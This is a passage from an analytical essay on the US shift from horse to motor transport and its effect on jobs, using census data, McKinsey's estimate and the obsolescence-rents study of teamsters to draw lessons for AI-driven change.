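# From horses to cars: what the replacement of horse transport shows about new work, and what it can say about AI

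## The horse economy and how motor vehicles replaced it

Between about 1900 and 1960, cars, trucks and tractors took over almost all the work of horses and mules in the United States. Trades that depended on horses shrank or vanished, while car making, repair, fuel, road building and trucking grew. Because the replacement was nearly complete and is well documented, it is a useful test case for a question AI has raised again, which is what new work appears when a machine takes over a whole line of work, and who gets it. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023), for instance, studies the men who drove horse teams as a parallel to today's truck drivers, who face the prospect of self-driving trucks.

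### What horses did

Most American horses worked on farms. The 1900 census counted 21.2 million horses, 86.8 percent of them on farms and ranges (reprinted in Roberts, *Number And Value Of Horses*). They pulled plows, cultivators, mowers and rakes. Farmers in the North and West relied mainly on horses and those in the South on mules, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) study.

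City horses were a small share of the total, but they were crowded into very little space. Manhattan had 130,000 horses in 1900 and Chicago had 74,000, according to *Horse-Drawn Vehicles in the City*, an account by The Henry Ford museum. They delivered freight and pulled carriages and cabs. In Philadelphia, horses also dug foundations, powered cranes and served the fire and sanitation departments, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia.

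The railroad had made horses busier. Nearly everything that went by rail needed a horse and wagon at both ends of the journey, and railroads often owned the largest horse fleets in a city, as Morris (2007) points out in *From Horse Power to Horsepower*. In ten large cities, the number of teamsters, who drove horse-drawn freight wagons, rose 328 percent between 1870 and 1900, while the population rose 105 percent. Economists would call the railroad a complement to the horse, because it made the horse more useful, and the truck a substitute, because it later took over the horse's work.

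Many trades depended on horses. The 1900 census counted 538,933 draymen, hackmen and teamsters, all of them drivers; 64,929 hostlers, who looked after horses in stables; and 33,656 livery stable keepers, who hired out horses and carriages (Chest of Books, *Population At Least 10 Years Of Age Engaged In Gainful Occupations*). Blacksmiths made horseshoes, and harness makers made tack. In 1909 the Census Bureau counted 82,944 people working in 5,492 carriage and wagon making establishments, excluding many small repair shops.

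Morris cites an estimate that a city horse ate 1.4 tons of oats and 2.4 tons of hay a year. At about five acres a horse, feeding the city horses alone took some fifteen million acres, roughly the area of West Virginia. That total is rough because the five acres come from one British farmer's calculation, but it fits a census count of about three million horses off farms.

### How many horses, and when they went

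Published figures for the number of horses and mules in 1920 run from about 25 million to 27.3 million, because some count only animals on farms. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) gives census counts of 19.8 million horses and 5.4 million mules on farms, a total of 25.2 million. Another 1.7 million horses and 0.4 million mules lived off farms, mostly in towns, which brings the total to 27.3 million. Csorba's figure of almost 26 million also covers only farms, but it comes from USDA's annual livestock estimates, not the census.

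On the widest count, the horse and mule population had already stopped growing, with about 27.5 million in 1910 and 27.3 million in 1920. The 1910 census took place in April and the 1920 census in January, so a difference that small means little. The annual series for farms alone peaked at 26.4 million in 1918 and 1919. Although the total was flat, there was a sharp change in the cities. The number of horses off farms fell by nearly half, from 3.18 million in 1910 to 1.71 million in 1920, while the number of horses on farms hardly moved and farm mules increased.

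After 1920 the number of farm animals fell too. The table gives animals and vehicles in millions. The animal figures for 1910 and 1920 are census counts, and those from 1930 on are the annual estimates that Csorba uses. The vehicle figures come from the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997), a compilation of state records with estimates to fill the gaps.

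| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Cars | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.0 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 1920 | 25.2 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 23.0 | 3.7 |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 27.5 | 4.9 |
| 1950 | 7.8 | 40.3 | 8.6 |
| 1958 | 3.3 | 56.9 | 11.1 |

Farms used the last few million horses and mules less than their number suggests. USDA's *Horses and Mules*, part of the 1959 farm census, reports that 31 percent of farms still kept at least one horse or mule, down from 80 percent in 1930. Csorba found that, of the farms that worked their animals at all in 1956, about two-thirds did so on fewer than ten days that year.

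### Cars, then trucks, then tractors

Horses lost their jobs one at a time, and in cities they lost the job of pulling streetcars before cars became important. The average New Yorker took 297 rides on horse-drawn streetcars in 1890. Over the following decade, electric streetcars took over that traffic.

Cars came next. Americans registered about 460,000 of them in 1910, over 8 million in 1920 and 23 million in 1929. The number of trucks rose from about 10,000 in 1910 to over one million in 1920 and 3.5 million in 1929. In New York, according to Morris, cars first outnumbered horses in traffic counts in 1912. Chicago still had 46,662 horse-drawn vehicles in 1916, alongside 65,651 automobiles, and the change was fastest in the 1920s, according to Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business*. By 1940 the city had fewer than 2,000 horse-drawn vehicles.

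Freight switched to motor vehicles later than passenger transport, partly because of cost and poor roads. Cavounidis and colleagues cite a 1913 comparison in *Scientific American* in which horses hauling half-ton and two-ton loads travelled more miles per dollar than gasoline trucks of the same size, but fewer than electric ones. The First World War sped up the switch. Armies bought trucks in large numbers and showed that they worked, factories had built capacity that the military no longer needed, and surplus army trucks flooded the civilian market until 1921. Truck registrations rose by almost 300,000 between 1918 and 1919. One writer in 1918 guessed that the war had brought the truck forward by perhaps twenty years. The jump in registrations fits the general claim that the war sped up adoption, but doesn't establish by how much.

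Farms took up the car long before the tractor. Lacy reports in *Wheels of Change* that in 1920, 31 percent of farms had a car, 4 percent a tractor and 2 percent a truck. Farmers made do by hitching the car to a plow, or by jacking it up and running a wood saw or cider press off the engine. There were about 246,000 tractors in 1920. By 1954 there were 4.69 million, compared with about 4.1 million horses and mules, according to census figures cited by Southeast AgNet (2026). Some sixty years passed between the arrival of the electric streetcar and the point when tractors outnumbered horses and mules on farms, so a hostler in a city stable and a farmer growing oats felt the change at very different times.

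### Why Americans took up the car so fast

No other country adopted motor vehicles this quickly. In 1929 Germany had 30 percent as many telephones per head as the United States but only 4 percent as many motor vehicles, so a general American tendency to adopt new technology first can't fully explain the lead. In *The Model T*, Eli, Hausman and Rhode (2025) ask why the United States adopted the car faster than other countries and why the car changed there from a luxury into a mass-market good between 1909 and 1919. Part of their answer is the Ford Model T, which went on sale in late 1908 and entered full mass production in 1913.

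The researchers had no randomized experiment to work with, so they compiled vehicle registrations by year, by state and, where available, by county. For prices abroad, they searched newspaper advertisements from 18 countries for 1914 and 19 countries for 1922.

In 1909 there was about one car for every 300 Americans. More than half the cars sold in 1908 cost over $1,375, at a time when a factory worker earned about $518 a year. California, Rhode Island and Massachusetts had the most cars per head in 1909, but by 1919 the leaders were South Dakota, Nebraska and Iowa. Car ownership also became less closely tied to income. In 1909 a state with one percent more income per head had, on average, well over one percent more cars per head, as is typical of a luxury. By 1919 it had well under one percent more.

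Much of the Model T's appeal was its low price. The assembly line cut the labor needed to assemble a chassis from 12.5 hours in the summer of 1913 to 2 hours and 38 minutes that December. In 1914 Ford built 260,722 cars with 13,000 employees, while all other American carmakers combined built 286,770 with 66,350. The price of the popular touring version fell from $950 in 1909 to $360 in 1916, according to Lacy. The car was also light and rode high off the ground, which suited dirt roads.

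The change in where people bought cars after the cheap Model T arrived shows that it did more than take customers from other makers. Eli and colleagues sorted the states into four groups by the rural share of their population. Before the Model T, cars per head had grown at a similar pace in all four. Between 1908 and 1915, they grew 840 percent in the least rural group and 1,320, 1,800 and 2,050 percent in the successively more rural groups. County records for 1922 show a similar pattern. Where the rural share of the population was ten percentage points higher, the Model T's share of cars was about 1.5 points higher, but ownership of other makes was not linked to rural population.

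The paper does not present this as proof. Rural America might have caught up in those years anyway, or country people might have wanted any cheap car and not the Ford in particular. The second objection seems weaker, because there was hardly another cheap car to buy: around 1913 the Model T made up 96 percent of cars sold for under $600. The first is harder to dismiss, though the states had been growing at similar rates until the Model T came out, and that timing is some evidence against it. Roads, car loans and dealers make cause and effect harder to separate, because they encouraged people to buy cars and also spread because people had bought them.

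Canada is the best foreign comparison. It had about half as many cars per head as the United States from 1912 to 1929, and lower incomes do not explain the gap, since Canada was richer than ten American states in both 1909 and 1929. In 1919 Manitoba had 524 cars per 10,000 people, while neighboring North Dakota had 1,261. A Model T cost roughly 20 to 50 percent more in Canada than in the United States, partly because of a 35 percent tariff on imported cars, and up to 150 percent more in some other countries. The evidence from Eli and colleagues supports the view that higher prices reduced car ownership, but they do not estimate how much of the gap price explains.

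For the history of work, the important change was the growth of the transport market. There were six cars for every 100 Americans at the end of 1919 and 19 at the end of 1929 (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, *Transportation Revolution*, 2021). Few city households had ever kept a horse, so many of the new drivers were not replacing one. The people who built, fuelled and repaired their cars were supporting travel that horses had never provided.

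### Sorting out what happened to the jobs

Displacement is the loss of work in a trade when a machine takes over tasks that people (or, in this case, horses) did. For example, a hostler was displaced when his employer replaced the horses with a truck. New work means occupations or job titles that did not exist before a given date, such as filling-station attendant. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks, such as repairing engines in 1915, that people do better or more cheaply than machines. These tasks raise the demand for labor again.

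Gross job creation counts only the jobs added, while net job creation subtracts the jobs lost. If a town gains 100 jobs in garages and loses 70 in stables, it has created 100 jobs gross and 30 net. An argument about technology can go wrong when one side uses gross figures and the other uses net.

The effect of motor vehicles on employment is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so changes in job counts can be misleading. Before 1900, the number of teamsters in the big cities had been growing three times as fast as the population. Without trucks, there might have been many more teamsters in 1930 than in 1910, in which case the fall from the 1910 level understates the work they lost to trucks. Some of the growth in factories and shops after 1910 would also have happened without cars,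 so cars did not cause all of it.

Whether new jobs appeared and whether displaced workers got them are separate questions that need separate evidence. A national count of mechanics can show that a new trade grew, but the count would be the same whether the mechanics were all former stable hands or had all come from farms while the old stable hands never worked again. To answer the second question, researchers have to trace the same men from one census to the next.

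## Counting the jobs lost and gained

National counts can show whether new jobs appeared, which is the simpler of those two questions. Every ten years the census counted the country's teamsters, hostlers and blacksmiths, and later its truck drivers and car mechanics. The counts are good enough to show a collapse or a boom, but they are much less reliable for smaller changes because the categories kept changing.

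### How the census counted occupations

At each census an enumerator visited every household and wrote down each person's occupation, more or less in the household's own words. Clerks then gave each answer a code. For the 1930 census they used the Census Bureau's *Index of Occupations*, a printed list based initially on the job titles people had given in 1900, 1910 and 1920, to match each job and industry to one of more than 500 groups. Two men who drove identical wagons could be put in different groups if one worked for a hauling firm and the other for a department store.

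According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2006), every census of the twentieth century used a different system for classifying occupations. Researchers now mostly rely on IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that recodes the old records into the 1950 categories. Even so, the bureau warns that some changes from one decade to the next may come from the data rather than the labor market.

Horse trades were especially exposed to this problem. Cavounidis and colleagues point out that from 1910 on, census coders put teamsters in certain industries under "laborers" or "deliverymen", which lowered the count of teamsters even if nobody changed jobs. Coachmen and footmen disappear from the tables after 1920 because in 1930 the bureau merged the few who were left with other servants. According to a footnote in the 1930 occupation report, on a page reproduced on the history website DoHistory,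 clerks probably classified some laundry deliverymen as chauffeurs. A man who delivered laundry by wagon in 1920 and by van in 1930 could therefore have been counted as changing occupations while working the same route for the same laundry.

The definition of a worker changed too. Up to 1930 the census counted "gainful workers", people aged ten and over who usually had a paid occupation, whether or not they were working at the time. From 1940 it counted the labor force, meaning people who had a job or were looking for one in a particular week. The census date also moved, from June 1 in 1900 to April 15 in 1910 and then to January 1 in 1920, when farms need fewer hands.

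Census Bureau statistician Alba Edwards tried to make the old counts comparable in *Comparative Occupation Statistics, 1870-1930*, published in 1943. Edwards added 819,287 workers to the 1920 total because the census had missed them, and removed 630,985 women from the 1910 count of farm laborers because it had included too many. Other researchers arrived at substantially different corrections for farm workers. The bureau kept Edwards's figures when it updated the series in 1958, in *Occupational Trends in the United States 1900 to 1950*, because it had no convincing evidence that another set was better.

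The Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation and Industry Statistics, 1930 and 1940* gives each selected occupation an adjustment factor to link the counts for 1910, 1920 and 1930 to the 1940 categories. If the factor is 1.10, a published count of 100,000 becomes 110,000. The further the factor is from 1.00, the less comparable the original figures were.

Edwards acknowledged that figures from before 1910 are often only roughly comparable with later ones, and that a small rise or fall in an occupation may come from a change in classification or a poor estimate. Errors tend to cancel out within a broad group, so the total for transportation is more reliable than the number of teamsters.

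### How many teamsters there were

Sources give four different figures for the number of teamsters in 1900. The published count of 538,933, which Chest of Books reprints, included drivers of hired carriages as well as freight wagons. Edwards's comparable figure, for men only, is 361,308. The Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics* gives about 374,000, and Cavounidis and colleagues counted 407,747. Popular accounts often use whichever figure is available. A Microsoft blog post about the horse economy gives 368,000 teamsters for 1890, but Edwards's series has 246,095 for that year. Anyone who compared the blog post's figure with Edwards's for 1900 would find no growth in a decade when the trade was growing quickly.

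Cavounidis and colleagues made their count from individual census records, which include the original wording of each answer. They started with everyone whom IPUMS codes as a teamster and added anyone whose written answer contained "team". Next they added men who had called themselves drivers, wagoners or draymen and worked in the trucking service industry, the 1950 name for local hauling. Finally they removed anyone whose answer mentioned trucks, motors, stables or grooms. Unlike Edwards's count, theirs includes deliverymen who worked for stores.

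In the table, Edwards and the recount cover men aged ten and over. The Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics* covers everyone aged 14 and over and rounds to the nearest thousand.

| Year | Edwards | Recount | Recount as a share of employed men | *Historical Statistics* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 361,308 | 407,747 | 1.75% | 374,000 |
| 1910 | 443,735 | 421,983 | 1.38% | 441,000 |
| 1920 | 419,450 | 350,657 | 1.07% | 412,000 |
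| 1930 | 111,178 | 177,815 | 0.47% | 120,000 |

All three series show the trade collapsing in the 1920s, but they differ on how far it fell and when the fall began. Edwards's figures show 333,000 fewer teamsters in 1930 than in 1910, and the recount shows 244,000 fewer. Between 1910 and 1920 Edwards's figure falls by only 5 percent, and he said that changes that small might not be real. The recount falls by 17 percent over the same decade, which is stronger evidence that men were leaving the trade before trucks were common. In the 1920s Edwards's figure falls by more than the recount, 73 percent compared with 49 percent.

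The recount is probably better for this purpose because it applies the same rule to every year and starts from what people wrote. It still depends on the keywords the researchers chose, and it counts a man who wrote just "driver" as a teamster only if he worked in certain industries.

### The other trades

People who worked with passenger horses and carriages lost their jobs earlier than teamsters did. According to Cavounidis and colleagues, the country had about 63,000 hostlers and other stable workers in 1910 and only 19,000 in 1920. Drivers of carriages and hacks (horse-drawn taxis) fell from 35,000 to 10,000. Coachmen and footmen, who worked for private households, fell from 25,667 to 2,427. Over the same ten years, the number of chauffeurs rose from 46,000 to 285,000.

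"Chauffeur" was a broader word then than it is now. The same two numbers appear in *Historical Statistics* under bus, taxi and truck drivers, so they cover people who drove any kind of motor vehicle for a living. The increase of 239,000 is more than twice the combined loss of 92,000 among hostlers, hack drivers and coachmen.

The next table, from *Historical Statistics*, follows some of the trades to 1950. The figures are in thousands. A dash means the table has no separate figure, not that the figure is zero.

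| Occupation | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teamsters | 441 | 412 | 120 | 31 | 23 |
| Blacksmiths and forgemen | 238 | 209 | 136 | 99 | 60 |
| Streetcar and subway motormen | 56 | 63 | 58 | 39 | 27 |
| Bus, taxi and truck drivers | 46 | 285 | 972 | 1,515 | 1,808 |
| Car-factory operatives | 21 | 125 | 170 | 208 | 371 |
| Filling-station and parking attendants | – | 18 | 144 | 245 | 253 |
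| Car mechanics | – | – | – | 448 | 693 |
| Whole workforce | 37,291 | 42,206 | 48,686 | 51,742 | 58,999 |

The table lists car mechanics separately only from 1940, when there were already 448,000 of them. Thousands of men must have been repairing cars in 1920, but the table counts them with other mechanics. It has no separate line for harness makers in any year. Such gaps are common because an occupation usually has to grow fairly large before statisticians give it a category, and a shrinking one can lose its category before it disappears.

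The number of blacksmiths fell more slowly than the number of teamsters, and the car caused only part of the fall. Many blacksmiths made and mended tools and machine parts, and the table's count also includes forgemen, who shaped hot metal in factories. So the fall of 178,000 between 1910 and 1950 combines the loss of horseshoeing with changes in metalworking that might have happened without the car.

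### The McKinsey estimate

The most quoted attempt to count the jobs lost and gained is in *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), a study of automation by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey & Company. It calculates that the car created 7.5 million jobs in the United States between 1910 and 1950 and destroyed 623,000. McKinsey puts the net gain of 6.9 million jobs at 11 percent of the 1950 workforce, or 11.7 percent if we use the Census Bureau's count of 59.0 million workers.

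McKinsey sorts the new jobs into four groups: car making, suppliers of materials and parts, services that cars made possible (such as repair shops and filling stations), and industries that use vehicles (such as trucking). This grouping is sensible because counting only car-factory jobs would miss most of the work. The table lists 371,000 car-factory operatives, about a fifth of the number of bus, taxi and truck drivers.

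Census occupations provide a rough check on the total. In the 1950 figures, the drivers, mechanics, car-factory operatives and attendants had jobs plainly tied to motor vehicles. Adding 186,000 owners and managers of filling stations, 119,000 in car and accessory sales, 86,000 in repair garages, and 72,000 garage laborers and car washers brings the count to 3.6 million. The same list for 1910 adds up to about 83,000, plus an unknown number of mechanics.

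The increase of about 3.5 million is a little under half of McKinsey's 7.5 million. The list leaves out many people who worked for the car industry, since the census counts a toolmaker or a typist at Ford under toolmakers or typists. It also leaves out steelworkers, tire makers and road crews. The gap of four million therefore doesn't show that McKinsey is wrong, because much of the total depends on which jobs in other industries are credited to the car.

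### Adding the missing losses

McKinsey's list of jobs lost to motor vehicles does not name teamsters. This is a strange omission, because teamsters were one of the largest groups of workers whose trade depended on horses, and trucks took over their work.

Adding the recount's fall of 244,000 teamsters between 1910 and 1930 raises the number of jobs destroyed from 623,000 to 867,000. Using Edwards's fall of 333,000 instead raises it to 956,000. With *Historical Statistics*, the count can run to 1950, McKinsey's end date. The number of teamsters had fallen by 418,000 by then, which brings the losses to just over a million.

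Adding the other trades, in case McKinsey left them out as well, raises the losses by another 344,000. The number of blacksmiths fell by 178,000, hostlers by 44,000, hack drivers by 25,000 and coachmen by 23,000. Cars and buses also took passengers from the electric streetcar, which had itself replaced the horse, and *Historical Statistics* shows 29,000 fewer motormen and 45,000 fewer conductors in 1950 than in 1910. The resulting total almost certainly overstates the losses, because it attributes every lost blacksmith and conductor job to motor vehicles, and McKinsey's 623,000 may already include some of the same jobs.

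| Version | Jobs destroyed | Net gain | Net gain as a share of the 1950 workforce | Jobs created per job destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As McKinsey gives it | 623,000 | 6.9 million | 11.7% | 12.0 |
| Plus teamsters, recount to 1930 | 867,000 | 6.6 million | 11.2% | 8.7 |
| Plus teamsters, Edwards to 1930 | 956,000 | 6.5 million | 11.1% | 7.8 |
| Plus teamsters, *Historical Statistics* to 1950 | 1,041,000 | 6.5 million | 10.9% | 7.2 |
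| Plus teamsters to 1950 and all the other trades | 1,385,000 | 6.1 million | 10.4% | 5.4 |

Even the harshest version of this objection lowers the net figure by only about a tenth, because the horse trades had few jobs compared with the 7.5 million gained. The estimate therefore still supports the claim that the new jobs far outnumbered the lost ones.

The last column changes much more. Including teamsters lowers the ratio of new jobs to lost jobs from twelve to one to about seven to one. If all the trades belong in the count, the number of people who had to find other work at least doubles. The omission matters to readers who care more about displaced workers than about the national total.

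McKinsey's total of 623,000 lost jobs also leaves out most of the decline in farm work, which is potentially a much bigger gap. Agricultural employment fell by 4.6 million between 1910 and 1950, and if tractors caused even a quarter of that fall, they destroyed more than a million jobs. Leaving tractors out is defensible because the estimate is about the car, but it makes the figure a poor summary of what happened when engines replaced horses.

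### What the car caused

The harder objection is that the 7.5 million is an accounting total, which compares the number of jobs in car-related industries in 1950 with the number in 1910. It would equal the car's effect on employment only if all those workers would have been jobless without cars, which is implausible.

The workforce grew by 21.7 million between 1910 and 1950, mostly because the population grew. McKinsey's net gain equals almost a third of that growth. Without cars, most of those people would still have needed to earn a living, and most would probably have found work in other industries, though they might have earned or produced less. The car very likely changed the kind of work people did far more than it changed the number who worked.

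A crude comparison supports this. The workforce was roughly 40 percent of a population of about 92 million in 1910, and 39 percent of about 151 million in 1950. If the car had added 6.9 million jobs to what the country would otherwise have had, one might expect that share to have risen, though it may have been pushed down because children stayed in school longer and more old people retired. The comparison can't rule out an effect on total employment, but it gives no sign of one as large as 11 percent.

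Driving shows most clearly how the number of jobs added in an occupation can differ from the number a technology created. Between 1910 and 1950 the number of bus, taxi and truck drivers rose by 1.76 million, and an accounting total can count all of these jobs as new. But in 1910 there were already 487,000 teamsters and motor drivers, or 1.3 percent of the workforce. At the same share, there would have been about 770,000 in 1950, most of them presumably driving horses. The actual number was 1.83 million, which suggests that motor vehicles added about 1.06 million driving jobs. The other 700,000 in the increase are jobs that teamsters would have held or that came with a growing country.

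That figure depends on the assumption that the share would have stayed at its 1910 level. The same calculation for teamsters shows how much such an assumption can matter. In the recount, the number of teamsters fell by 244,000 between 1910 and 1930. Here is what the loss looks like with three different guesses about what would have happened without trucks:

| Assumption about 1930 without trucks | Teamsters expected in 1930 | Jobs lost to trucks |
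|---|---|---|
| Teamsters keep their 1900 share of employed men | 664,000 | 486,000 |
| Teamsters keep their 1910 share | 526,000 | 348,000 |
| The share keeps falling as fast as it did from 1900 to 1910 | 251,000 | 73,000 |

The largest estimate is more than six times the smallest, and the census can't be used to determine which is right. The trade's rapid growth in big cities before 1900 supports a high figure. But its share fell between 1900 and 1910, when the country had only about 10,000 trucks, which supports a low one, though the coding change of 1910 may explain some of that fall.

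Jobs also disappeared for reasons other than the car. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of bartenders fell from about 101,000 to 26,000 because of the coming of Prohibition, a larger loss than that of hostlers and hack drivers combined. A table of occupations doesn't give causes, so a reader needs outside knowledge to tell that the car displaced the hostlers but not the bartenders.

The same problem can make a before-and-after count overstate the jobs that cars created at suppliers. Suppose an industry employed 100,000 people in 1910 and grew only as fast as the workforce, reaching 158,000 by 1950. If it also sold some of its output to car makers, the count might credit the car with some or all of the extra 58,000 jobs, although the industry had grown no faster than average. Steel is an obvious case, because it went into bridges and office buildings as well as cars. Any estimate of the steel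 jobs created by the car depends on how the analyst divides up the industry's workforce.

A family that paid $360 for a Model T in 1916 could not spend that money on a piano or new furniture. The estimate counts the jobs gained at Ford but leaves out the jobs that those other purchases would have created. If families would have spent the money anyway, and if pianos took about as much labor as cars, buying cars moved work from one factory to another and created very little.

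This objection can go too far. Cars saved time and widened the area in which people could work and shop. Trucks eventually made goods cheaper to move, which left people with more to spend on other things. Cars also led governments to spend on roads and encouraged people to borrow, and in a slump that extra spending could put unemployed people to work. So the true effect on total employment could have been positive, and even large for a few years at a time. The accounting total cannot settle this, because it leaves out the spending and hiring that the car replaced.

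### What a causal estimate would need

To find out how cars affected employment, a researcher would need places that got cars at different times for reasons unrelated to their job markets. Comparing counties with many cars to counties with few won't work, because prosperous counties bought more cars and hired more people.

The Model T appealed most to rural buyers, so its spread might offer a way to measure the car's effect on jobs. Cavounidis and colleagues have shown that census records can be sorted into occupations by a consistent rule. A researcher could match car registrations by county with the full census records for 1910, 1920 and 1930, and ask whether counties better suited to the Model T gained or lost jobs compared with similar counties nearby. The weakness is that rural counties differed from towns in many other ways, and the farm boom and bust around the First World War affected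 them most.

Another way to estimate the car's net effect on jobs might be to compare places on either side of the Canadian border. Manitoba and North Dakota had similar crops and climates, but a Canadian tariff raised the price of a Ford in Manitoba, which had far fewer cars per head. If the car created many more jobs than it destroyed, a larger share of adults should have had jobs in North Dakota once the gap in car ownership opened up. But the tariff also protected Canadian factories, so it could have affected jobs apart from its effect on car ownership.

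Even a good local comparison would not give the national figure. If two counties have 1,000 workers each and only one gets cars, 100 people might move there from the other county to work in garages. The county with cars would then have 1,100 workers and the other would have 900. Comparing the two would show a difference of 200 jobs, although the country as a whole had gained none. A local comparison can also undercount new jobs. When a farmer in Iowa bought a Ford, most of the factory work was in Michigan, so a comparison between Iowa counties would miss it.

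A national estimate of jobs lost and gained would need records of where the money and the workers came from. Household budgets from before and after a family bought a car would show what the family gave up to pay for it. The order books of steel, glass and rubber companies would show how much of their output went to car makers, which would be a better basis than a rule of thumb for estimating how many of their workers supplied the car industry. Records of hours worked would also help, because the census counts two part-time attendants as two jobs and one full-time hostler as one.

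## Following individual teamsters

Researchers need linked census records, which match the same person in two censuses ten years apart, to see what became of individual teamsters. Cavounidis and colleagues used them to follow teamsters from 1900 to 1930 in a working paper released in 2023 and revised in 2024. They wanted to know how workers behave when they expect a machine to take over their trade but don't know when. They theorize that pay rises before the machine arrives, because young people avoid the trade and employers have to pay more to fill the jobs. They call this extra pay an obsolescence rent.

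### Why pay can rise in a doomed trade

In the model, everyone works for two periods, one when young and one when old, and a new generation starts work each period. A young worker picks a trade and, in the simplest version, keeps it for life. The more people in the trade, the lower its wage. A new technology may arrive and permanently cut what employers will pay for any given number of workers. Nobody knows when this shock will come, but it has the same chance of arriving in every period.

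This gives three stages. In the no-shock stage, workers expect demand to stay as it is. In the anticipation stage, which the paper calls "anticipatory dread", they know the shock may come. In the aftermath, the shock has come and they expect demand to stay low.

A young worker enters the trade if

(*w* today − *θ*) + *δ* × (expected *w* tomorrow − *θ*) > 0

where *w* is the trade's wage minus what other work pays, *θ* is how much the worker dislikes the trade, measured in money, and *δ* is how much a dollar next period is worth today. The threat of a shock lowers the expected wage tomorrow, so fewer people enter at any given wage today.

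This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 100 young men in a town start work in each generation, and other work pays $10 a week. The man who minds driving horses least will do it for $10.10, the next for $10.20, and so on up to $20. Employers pay each teamster $20 a week minus five cents for every teamster in town. If trucks arrive, employers will pay $12.50 minus one and a quarter cents for every teamster. For simplicity, a dollar next period is worth a dollar now.

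Without trucks, 50 men from each generation become teamsters, 100 in all, and the wage is $15, just enough to attract the fiftieth man. Now suppose everyone learns that trucks have a one-in-two chance of arriving each period. If 50 young men still entered, they would earn $15 now and could expect about $13.30 later, an average of roughly $14.16. At that average, the last nine would refuse. Having fewer teamsters raises the wage, which brings some of those men back, until there are 45 entrants and the wage is $15.50. The 50-cent increase over the original wage is the obsolescence rent.

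| Stage | Young men who enter | All teamsters | Weekly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 50 | 100 | $15.00 |
| Anticipation | 45 | 90 | $15.50 |
| Trucks have just arrived | 18 | 63 | $11.71 |
| Aftermath, once settled | 20 | 40 | $12.00 |

The wage is lowest just after trucks arrive, because the 45 older men are stuck in the trade and there is too little work for them. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that the stages come in this order for any downward-sloping demand.

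The example also shows how easily a researcher can mismeasure a shock. Comparing the anticipation stage with the aftermath gives a loss of 50 jobs and $3.50 a week, but the full loss, measured from the no-shock stage, is 60 jobs and $3.00 a week. A study of teamsters that starts in 1920 would likewise miss the men who had already stayed out of the trade because they expected trucks.

The researchers then let some workers change trades when they get old. An older man who is free to move only has to consider the current wage, since he will retire before the next period. At $15.50, the first 55 older men in the example would enter the trade, compared with 45 of the young. Their arrival would push the wage down a little, but the trade would still have more old workers than young ones. If enough people can move, it can even have more old workers than it had before anyone worried about trucks.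 In an NPR interview carried by GBH (2024), Kevin Lang, one of the economists, imagined an older worker in a low-paid job looking at truck drivers' wages and thinking, "Maybe that's actually a good thing for me to get into."

Older workers who join late are the best evidence for distinguishing this theory from a simpler one. Shrinking trades usually get older because young people stop joining, while older workers stay because their skills are worth little elsewhere. This simpler theory explains why older workers don't leave, but not why any would join.

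### Did teamsters see the truck coming?

The theory applies only if workers expected trucks before trucks took their jobs. Cavounidis and colleagues place this anticipation stage between about 1910 and 1919. Their evidence is mostly what people could read at the time. They found 96 articles in *Scientific American* with "truck" in the title from 1911 to 1920, compared with 11 from 1901 to 1910, only six of which were about what we would now call trucks.

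Newspapers were slower to change. In 1915 a Boston paper was still discussing a mixed system of horses and motors, and the researchers found a clear change of tone only after the war. So a teamster who relied on newspapers might have had no strong reason to worry until 1918 or 1919, just before the shock. The researchers allow for this by saying that the risk rose quickly during the decade, but their model keeps it constant. None of this evidence comes from teamsters themselves.

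### Who joined and who stayed

The researchers calculated two rates for each age. The entry rate is the share of men in other jobs who had become teamsters by the next census. The retention rate is the share of teamsters with a job ten years later who were still teamsters. They divided each rate by its 1900 to 1910 value for men of the same age, so 100 percent means no change from that decade.

Compared with the earlier rates, men who were 20 in 1910 were about 66 percent as likely to become teamsters over the next ten years, and men of that age who were already teamsters were about 80 percent as likely to stay. Both percentages rose with age and passed 100 among the oldest men. Older men had become more likely to take up driving horses, as the model predicts and the simpler theory does not. In the 1920s both percentages were below 100 at every age and lowest for the young, apart from a small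 reversal among the very youngest.

A comparison with general laborers helps test whether older men were just less willing to change jobs in those years. General labor was the biggest non-farm source of new teamsters and the biggest non-farm destination for men who left. For laborers, the rates hardly changed with age, apart from a modest upward slope in entry between 1910 and 1920.

The share of the very oldest workers who drove teams also rose between 1910 and 1920. Ageing alone can't explain this rise. Ten years earlier, the men who reached old age by 1920 had been less likely to be teamsters than the men who reached it by 1910, so the share should have fallen if everyone had kept the same occupation.

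The baseline is the weak point, because the trade was already getting older between 1900 and 1910, when there were hardly any trucks. Cavounidis and colleagues take this as an early sign of anticipation, but slower growth in the trade could also explain it. By their count, the number of teamsters more than doubled between 1880 and 1900 and then nearly stopped growing. A trade that stops growing takes on fewer beginners, so it ages whether or not anyone fears being replaced by a machine. The unusual entry of older men after 1910 is harder to explain that way, but the evidence for it comes from the oldest age groups, which have the fewest men.

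Linking also creates errors, because researchers match men on details such as name, age and birthplace, and some matches are wrong. Only about one employed man in 100 was a teamster in 1920, so a teamster linked to the wrong man will nearly always seem to have left the trade. If one match in ten is wrong, about ten of every 100 teamsters will seem to have left, whatever they really did. Comparing each decade with 1900 to 1910 removes much of this problem, provided the error rate stayed about the same. The comparison doesn't help with men who can't be linked at all, who may have differed from the rest.

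Both rates also leave out men who stopped working, because they cover only men who had a job at both censuses. This matters most for older teamsters. If a 60-year-old lost his job in 1925 and never found another, he would be left out of the calculation, and the retention rate would be too high. Cavounidis and colleagues cite a recent study by James Bessen and others, which found that workers over 50 suffered most when their employer automated, mainly because they stopped working. The rates can also wrongly include men without work, because the census up to 1930 could still list an unemployed man as a teamster.

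### Where the leavers went

The linked records include about 60,000 men in each decade who left horse driving for another job. The table gives the percentage who went into each of the main occupations, by their age at the later census.

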